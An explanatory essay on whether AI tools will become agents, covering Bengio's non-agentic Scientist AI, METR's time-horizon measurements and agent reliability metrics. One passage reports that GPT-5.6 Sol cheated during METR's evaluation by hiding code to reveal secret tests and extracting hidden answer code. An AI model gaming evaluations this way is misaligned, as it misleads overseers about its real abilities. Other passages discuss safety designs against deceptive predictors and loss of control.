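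Drexler concludes from this that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". Customers pay for services, and no single service needs every ability. A collection of services that can develop any ability on request could therefore meet any demand an AGI could. The collection could include agents, as long as each has a bounded task.

One part of Drexler's argument has held up poorly. Developers found that a single large model could translate, write programs and draft contracts, so they didn't need to build a separate system for each. This doesn't refute his claim that agency is optional, since a general model can still do bounded jobs. But his argument shows, at most, that we could do without AGI agents, and his own concessions are a bigger problem for anyone hoping they won't arrive. He accepts that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make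 AGI agents easier to build, and that someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and his co-authors want a system that has broad and perhaps superhuman knowledge but no goals. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, giving more weight to simple ones that fit well. An inference machine then estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true by averaging over the theories. Suppose two equally weighted theories put the chance that a new drug causes harm at 0% and 40%. The system should report 20%, whereas an ordinary model might rely on one theory and give an overconfident figure.

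Given the data and the initial weights on theories, each question has one correct probability. A perfectly trained system would give that probability, so it could not choose an answer for its effects. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean by removing goal-directedness. A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves in order to win. A language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed, but the further training that turns it into a helpful assistant usually makes it so.

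A formal version followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add two rules for training the predictor:

- The training data must distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A story in which a robot begs to stay switched on then counts as evidence about what people write, and the predictor has less reason to imitate the robot.
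- Training must never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it. The predictor can forecast the consequences of its own answers, but those consequences can't affect which predictor the training process selects.

They then prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any one level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

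Those figures are invented, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. R may be small because a serious deception would take many false answers that all fit together, which is very unlikely to arise by accident. C may be small because training gives no direct signal in favour of such deceptions. Both arguments are plausible, but the proof assumes that R and C are small. The paper also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes, and it specifies what the data labelling must achieve without giving a finished method. Scientist AI is still a design, so the row for broad, superhuman non-agents remains empty.

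The design can still include agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate agent might propose installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts what would happen, and ordinary code can block any action whose estimated risk is too high. Any goals are in code that people can inspect, which is an advantage over having them hidden in a model's weights. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the results, which is the same loop that turns a language model into a coding agent.

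### Why tools might become agents

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. One is commercial and follows from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up part of a process helps less as the rest takes up more of the total time. Suppose an AI takes an hour to prepare a piece of work and a person takes an hour to check it. Removing the person would make the process twice as fast. If a better AI does its part in one minute, removing the person would make the process 61 times as fast. Keeping a person in the process therefore slows it by a larger factor as AI improves, even if the person works as well as before.

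The person may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

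Drexler replies that speed matters most in "tactical" decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority and to lose little by doing so.

This is convincing for a president or a company's board, but much less so for most paid work, which consists of many small decisions that nobody senior wants to review. A programmer who had to approve every command would lose much of the benefit of a coding agent. Bengio and colleagues, who support non-agentic AI, also expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems, so they call for global coordination as well as a safer design. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters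 could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas.

Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to learn from will learn faster. For example, a system might have to find the place on a line where the labels on points change from "no" to "yes". If it sees labelled points at random, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the change to within a thousandth of the line. If it can choose the points, ten are enough, because it can ask about the middle, discard half the line, and repeat. Another example is AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games until it was about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

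Gwern also argues that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The weak point in Gwern's argument is its broad definition of an action. It includes choosing which part of an image to process and which examples to train on, and neither requires a goal in the outside world. Bengio and colleagues would allow a component that chooses which database to search, as long as its success is measured by better predictions. AlphaGo's practice games took place entirely inside a computer. Gwern therefore shows that making choices helps, but not that a system must pursue goals in the world to become highly intelligent. The argument is stronger where no good simulation exists. A system can't learn to run a business by playing against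 itself, so it may have to try things with real customers.

Training agents on long tasks might also make them more general. To finish a week-long project, an agent has to plan, keep track of what it has done, notice when an approach is failing and work out how unfamiliar things fit together. People use these skills in nearly every job. If reinforcement learning on long tasks teaches these skills, developers trying only to build a better coding agent could end up with a more general system. Drexler accepts that human-like learning may be essential to developing general intelligence, but thinks developers can apply the resulting skills to bounded tasks.

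It is also possible that the training mostly teaches habits that work in software, where an agent can run tests to see immediately whether it has succeeded. Whether the skills carry over to other work is an empirical question.

The pressure to turn capable tools into agents looks strong, and doing so takes little extra work once a capable general model exists. Making a narrow agent general is much harder. For example, giving a self-driving car more permissions would not enable it to do a lawyer's work. A superintelligent system that isn't an agent seems possible, but everyone with access to it would have to make a deliberate effort to keep it that way.

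### Jobs and harm without AGI

An employer who wants to automate a job doesn't need a system that can do every job. An agent that can only handle refund requests can replace some of the people who handle them. It doesn't have to match the best of those people, provided it is cheap enough and its mistakes are tolerable. Forecasts that assume job losses will start only with AGI will therefore miss any that happen before it.

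The same goes for accidents. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour when faulty software sent many unintended orders. The software was nowhere near general, and nobody would have called it intelligent, but it had authority to trade and acted faster than people could work out what was wrong. Gwern uses the case to show why competition makes such accidents more likely, since a high-speed trading firm can't stay profitable if people check many of its decisions.

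Tools can do damage too. An app that only gives directions can make traffic worse in an area when thousands of drivers follow it. Bostrom warned that even an oracle that works exactly as intended could give whoever controls it enormous power. Removing agency therefore mainly reduces the risk that the system itself escapes human control, and doesn't make the system safe in general. Bengio and colleagues think such an escape requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together.

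### When progress in agents is evidence about AGI

Agents can improve for reasons that have little to do with generality. A developer might write a better scaffold, spend more money on each attempt, or train the model on more tasks like those in the test. A user might give the agent more permissions. A gain is evidence that AGI is closer only if it is more likely when AI is becoming general than when it isn't.

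Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much an advance in agents should raise someone's estimate that AI is close to AGI. Suppose someone thinks the chance is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and agents then get much better at programming. This person thinks the advance was 90% likely if AGI is close, but 60% likely even if it isn't, because companies train so heavily on programming. Dividing 90 by 60 gives 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%.

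Suppose instead that the same agents also improve a lot at legal work and at planning experiments, without special training in either. If such improvement is 80% likely when AGI is close and 20% likely otherwise, seeing it multiplies the odds that AGI is close by four and raises the probability from 20% to 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the change in probability depends heavily on where the gains appear and what caused them.

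Treating agents' progress as progress towards AGI requires assuming, at least, that the improvement comes largely from the model, that it extends to kinds of work the developers didn't train for, and that the abilities agents still lack also improve. The third assumption may not hold, because an agent could go from finishing one-hour programming tasks to finishing one-month tasks while its score for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test stayed at zero.

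## How long a task can agents finish, and how fast is that growing?

The best public AI agents now succeed about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published that estimate in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. They work at METR, a research non-profit whose measurements are the best-known evidence on how fast agents are improving. The figure for GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, was about four minutes on an earlier set of METR's tasks.

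These figures are time horizons, the task lengths, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years because early models fail nearly everything and later ones pass nearly everything. Human working time gives a single scale for comparing models from GPT-2 in 2019, at two seconds, to today's agents.

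### Timing people and testing agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
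| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Write custom graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

A program scores every task automatically, so these are all verifiable tasks.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours,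 while the ordinary average is two and a half. Some tasks have no usable human times, so a researcher or outside expert estimates their length.

METR then puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, and runs the agent on each of the main tasks several times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Kwa and colleagues ran each task about eight times. METR now runs each one six times, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on how well people did. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating.

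The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task.
- t is the length of the task in human working time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β (beta) is the slope. The larger it is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm. It makes equal ratios count as equal steps, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty.
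- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a task is exactly as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 50%. METR knows t for each task and whether each run succeeded, and it fits h and β to these data. It also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 related tasks counts only as much as four unrelated ones. This stops an agent from getting a long horizon by being good at one kind of puzzle.

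To get an interval around the estimate, METR randomly resamples the tasks and the attempts at them thousands of times and refits the curve each time. It then plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time.

### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

Few people would rely on an agent that fails half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. These follow from the same curve. The logistic function equals 0.8 when e^(−x) is 0.25, which means x = log 4, or about 1.386. Setting p to 0.8 therefore gives:

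β(log h − log t) = 1.386

log t = log h − 1.386/β

t = h × exp(−1.386/β)

For the 80% horizon to be five times shorter than the 50% horizon, exp(−1.386/β) has to equal 1/5. Then 1.386/β = log 5, which is about 1.609, so β is about 0.86. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of ten hours would do as follows:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
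| 10 hours | 50% |
| 50 hours | 20% |

Each fivefold increase in task length divides the odds of success by four. The agent has a real chance of finishing jobs well beyond its horizon, but it still fails about one in 17 jobs that are under half an hour long.

A factor of five is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that 80% horizons had doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original tasks, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong. The ratio between them is about 5.5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

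With β at 0.86, the formula would put the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so the ten-hour agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate and because measuring one properly would take many more very short tasks.

### The measurements so far

METR has changed its tasks twice since the 2025 paper. In January 2026 it moved to a suite of 228 tasks, described in its *Time Horizon 1.1*, and in November it added much harder ones. The dates below are model release dates, except in the last two rows, which show when METR published the result.

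| Model | Date | Tasks | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
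| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| Best public models | November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | – |

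Only figures from the same suite of tasks are directly comparable. When METR switched suites in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%. METR had added, removed and repaired tasks. It had also changed the software used to run them, but found that this made only a small difference.

In March, METR lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to just under 12 hours. METR explained in a research note that its calculation had included an extra term that penalised steep curves. The term made curves fall too gently, so for strong agents they crossed the 50% line too late. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

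By May the suite was too easy. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limit of the test as well as the model's ability.

Cheating also made METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. METR tested the model before OpenAI released it in June, and detected more cheating than in any other public model run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on which cheating runs it detected and how it counted them.

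Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November tasks include some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers; agents did worse on tasks that called for judgement. The increase from 16 hours in May to 27 in November can't be used to work out a growth rate, because the tasks changed and the same agent could easily have a longer horizon on one suite than on the other.

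### Doubling every seven months, or every 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or roughly every seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. They also noticed that o3 was above the trend, which suggested that growth might have sped up. Later data supported this. The January results give quite different doubling times depending on where the trend line starts:

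| Trend starts in | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for 2019 uses their old scores.

Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 (2^(12/7)), while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about 10 (2^(12/3.6)). After two years, the factors are about 11 and 100. Using the January data, the post *METR Time Horizons* similarly put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024.

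November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the 131 and 89 days in the table. This is good evidence that the faster pace has continued, but not that growth has sped up again.

The measured growth rate depends partly on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs mentioned earlier, horizons doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time for models from the same period was 143 days. They suspected that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified had in mind a project's own maintainers, who make easy repairs very quickly, and so set the times for easy tasks too low.

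Other measures of AI progress partly support a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems without external tools. The difference may be because developers haven't focused on that kind of set-up in reinforcement learning. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could easily have missed a real change. The WeirdML result is a reason not to assume that progress has sped up on every kind of task, but it is weak evidence against METR's trend.

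Better recovery from mistakes explains part of the growth. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a year later. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it repeated an action that had already gone wrong, while o1 did so only twice. The main problem for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although the tasks o1 failed were harder.

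### What a time horizon doesn't mean

METR's chart is now famous well outside AI research. A time horizon alone can't support the conclusion that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people who post the chart online often imply it.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do a task, not how long the agent spends on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent that runs for a week doesn't necessarily have a one-week horizon, since it may just be slow or stuck.

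METR doesn't count a long list of short tasks as a long task either. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR treats this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

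The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of finishing a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its horizon on the original suite. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the last group.

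METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, much like a freelancer or a new employee, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of someone's job. People who know a project are far quicker. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of changes to METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The agents' results on those changes fitted the contractors' times, and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

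We also can't convert a horizon into the share of jobs agents could do, because we don't know how much of each job consists of self-contained tasks with a clear test of success. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### How uncertain are the horizons?

The time horizon of a leading agent could easily be half or twice the published figure. METR attributes this uncertainty mainly to the choice of tasks, which matters most for the longest horizons because there are few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human completion times for only five of them.

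Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated times of over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its horizon might have been a little or a lot longer than these tasks, but there were no harder ones to test it on, so the interval extended to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

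A handful of tasks can also change the estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on those tasks. When METR left them out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

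The horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve METR fits. Under METR's formula, a strong agent should almost never fail a very short task. Real agents occasionally do, and the curve can only fit those failures by becoming flatter overall, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To measure the effect, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the agent's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

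The real model's 80% horizon was therefore only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. This wide gap isn't strong evidence that newer agents are getting more erratic, because METR predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better when it gave every model the same β. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the gap doesn't widen with newer models.

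Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and questioned whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the size of each step from the data, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

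GPT-4 was in that flat stretch, so trends that start in 2023 or 2024 may include some growth that came easily. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour horizon. Opus 4.6 came out about a year later with a horizon 12 times as long, a doubling time of roughly 3.3 months. Even if its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the doubling time would be about five months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

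The human times are also imprecise. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempt times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high, so METR has probably overestimated the leading agents' 50% horizons. Its best guess was a correction of about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

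*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR calculates human times from successful attempts, so someone who works on a task for five hours and then gives up has no effect on its recorded length. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of METR's human times being all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. This moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

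The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The horizons changed much more. The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on the ratios between older and newer models' horizons. If the estimates of how long tasks take humans are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the ratios stay the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, and true growth would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated instead, growth would look faster than it is.

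### When might agents reach a month?

A working month is about 167 hours, or about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best public agents will reach it in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. If they go back to doubling every seven months, it will take about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their own trend and got mid-2028 to mid-2031, so even the slower path would reach a working month at the early end of that range.

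That is for a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the tasks agents can complete are one-fifth as long, so reaching 80% on month-long tasks would take another 2.3 doublings. This would add about eight months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one.

These dates depend more on the pace of growth than on the starting point. If the true horizon today is half the reported one, agents will need one extra doubling, which delays the date based on the faster pace by only 3.6 months.

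The trend might not last. METR fits an exponential because it matches the data better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, but growth that will eventually level off can look exponential in its early stages. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and without one it can't estimate where growth would level off. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing budgets that goes to reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing so once that share is large. The November figure suggests that this limit hadn't yet slowed growth much.

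The measure may also become much less informative at that length. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide up an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects can be split into shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do about 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since somebody has to understand the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough to hand it out might take two months. But by March 2026, agents had already done some very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Those jobs were far beyond the agents' measured horizons, so agents may well complete many month-long projects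 before the trend line reaches 167 hours.

Finding out when agents can finish month-long tasks will be expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a single month-long task would take around 668 hours of skilled work, more than a quarter of the time people spent on all the tasks in the 2025 paper.

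## Are agents becoming more reliable, or only more capable?

Agents have clearly become more reliable in one sense, since they fail much less often at tasks of a given length than they did two years ago. But a success rate is an average over many tasks, so a user can't learn from it whether a request that worked yesterday will work again today, whether rewording it would change the result, whether the agent can detect its own failures, or how much damage a failure might do. Agents have improved more slowly and less evenly in these respects.

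### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability q, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes the task with probability q^n. Small differences in q then make a big difference to long tasks:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps it can do with 80% success | Steps it can do with 50% success |
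|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 11 | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves its error rate, which doubles the length of task it finishes half the time. A test of single steps would barely detect this improvement.

Agents can notice and repair mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always make them fail the task. An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong and repairs none of them has a 50% chance of completing a 34-step task. If it repairs half its mistakes, it has the same chance of completing a 69-step task, and if it repairs nine in ten, a task of about 346 steps. An agent that gets better at fixing its mistakes can therefore complete much longer tasks, even if it makes mistakes just as often.

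### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this arithmetic to METR's results. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of finishing a task of length t, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

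The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log 0.8 / log 0.5, which is 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Higher standards cost much more:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
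| 80% | 1/3 | 3.2 hours | 1 year | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1.5 hours | 2 years | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 9 minutes | 4 years | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 52 seconds | 6 years | 34 months |

The delay is the time from when an agent first completes tasks of a given length with 50% success to when one completes them at the higher rate. Ord used the seven-month doubling time and rounded to whole years. The last column uses the same formula with METR's latest figure.

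The measured gap is wider, with 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord suggested in a footnote that the gap is wider because some tasks are harder than others per minute of human time. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks in a test and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at a task length of 38 minutes and to 50% at 2.6 hours. The 50% horizon is then about four times as long as the 80% horizon, even though the failure rate within each task is constant.

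Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A reanalysis of METR's data had used the more flexible Weibull distribution, in which a number k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents and came to 0.37 for humans. The agents' k had changed little as models improved, and progress had come almost entirely from a lower failure rate at every task length.

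That last finding is useful, but the title of Ord's post doesn't follow from the data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant failure rate. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, which would normally indicate a falling failure rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks looks the same as an agent that becomes less likely to fail the longer it works, because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures. Zhao proved that METR's curves are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within a task.

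Another explanation doesn't involve accumulating failures. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length somewhat like an opponent's chess rating. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). This makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is very close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. The same post suggests that this fits the data about as well as the half-life model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)* found that exponential decay and METR's curve ranked models very similarly on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Because different curves can fit similarly well, a good fit is weak evidence about why agents fail.

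The choice of curve matters a lot for anyone who needs a 99% success rate. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes under the half-life model and about three minutes under METR's formula. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a horizon 20 times shorter than METR's formula does, which would be about nine seconds. There isn't enough data yet to determine which is right.

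### Two agents that both average 50%

Repeated runs of the same task give information that no curve of this kind can. For example, agents A and B could each succeed in half their attempts, even if A always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

Researchers use two measures to distinguish capable agents from reliable ones. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

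| Attempts (k) | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Agent B is better when a user can easily check the results and try again, such as when a program has good tests. Agent A is better when the first attempt has to be right, such as when issuing a refund or emailing a customer. A user can learn which tasks agent A can do and give it only those, which isn't possible with agent B.

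To estimate these measures, researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* gives the formulas, in which C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, and pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. The formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An agent that has cancelled a customer's flight can't start the task over, so researchers have to reset the environment between runs.

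According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals (2026)*, researchers often report only an agent's average success rate, and too often from a single run. *BC-Bench (2026)*, a test of coding agents on business software, instead reports the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs. It leaves out pass@k because its developers don't expect people to retry tasks repeatedly when using the agents.

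Real agents are somewhere between A and B. *Beyond pass@1 (2026)* reports an early result from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, where OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt but only 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If GPT-4o had been like agent B, with a 61% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight only 2% of the time, so there must have been a good number of tasks it could do dependably. GPT-5's results were also a mixture near its horizon, where it always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third.

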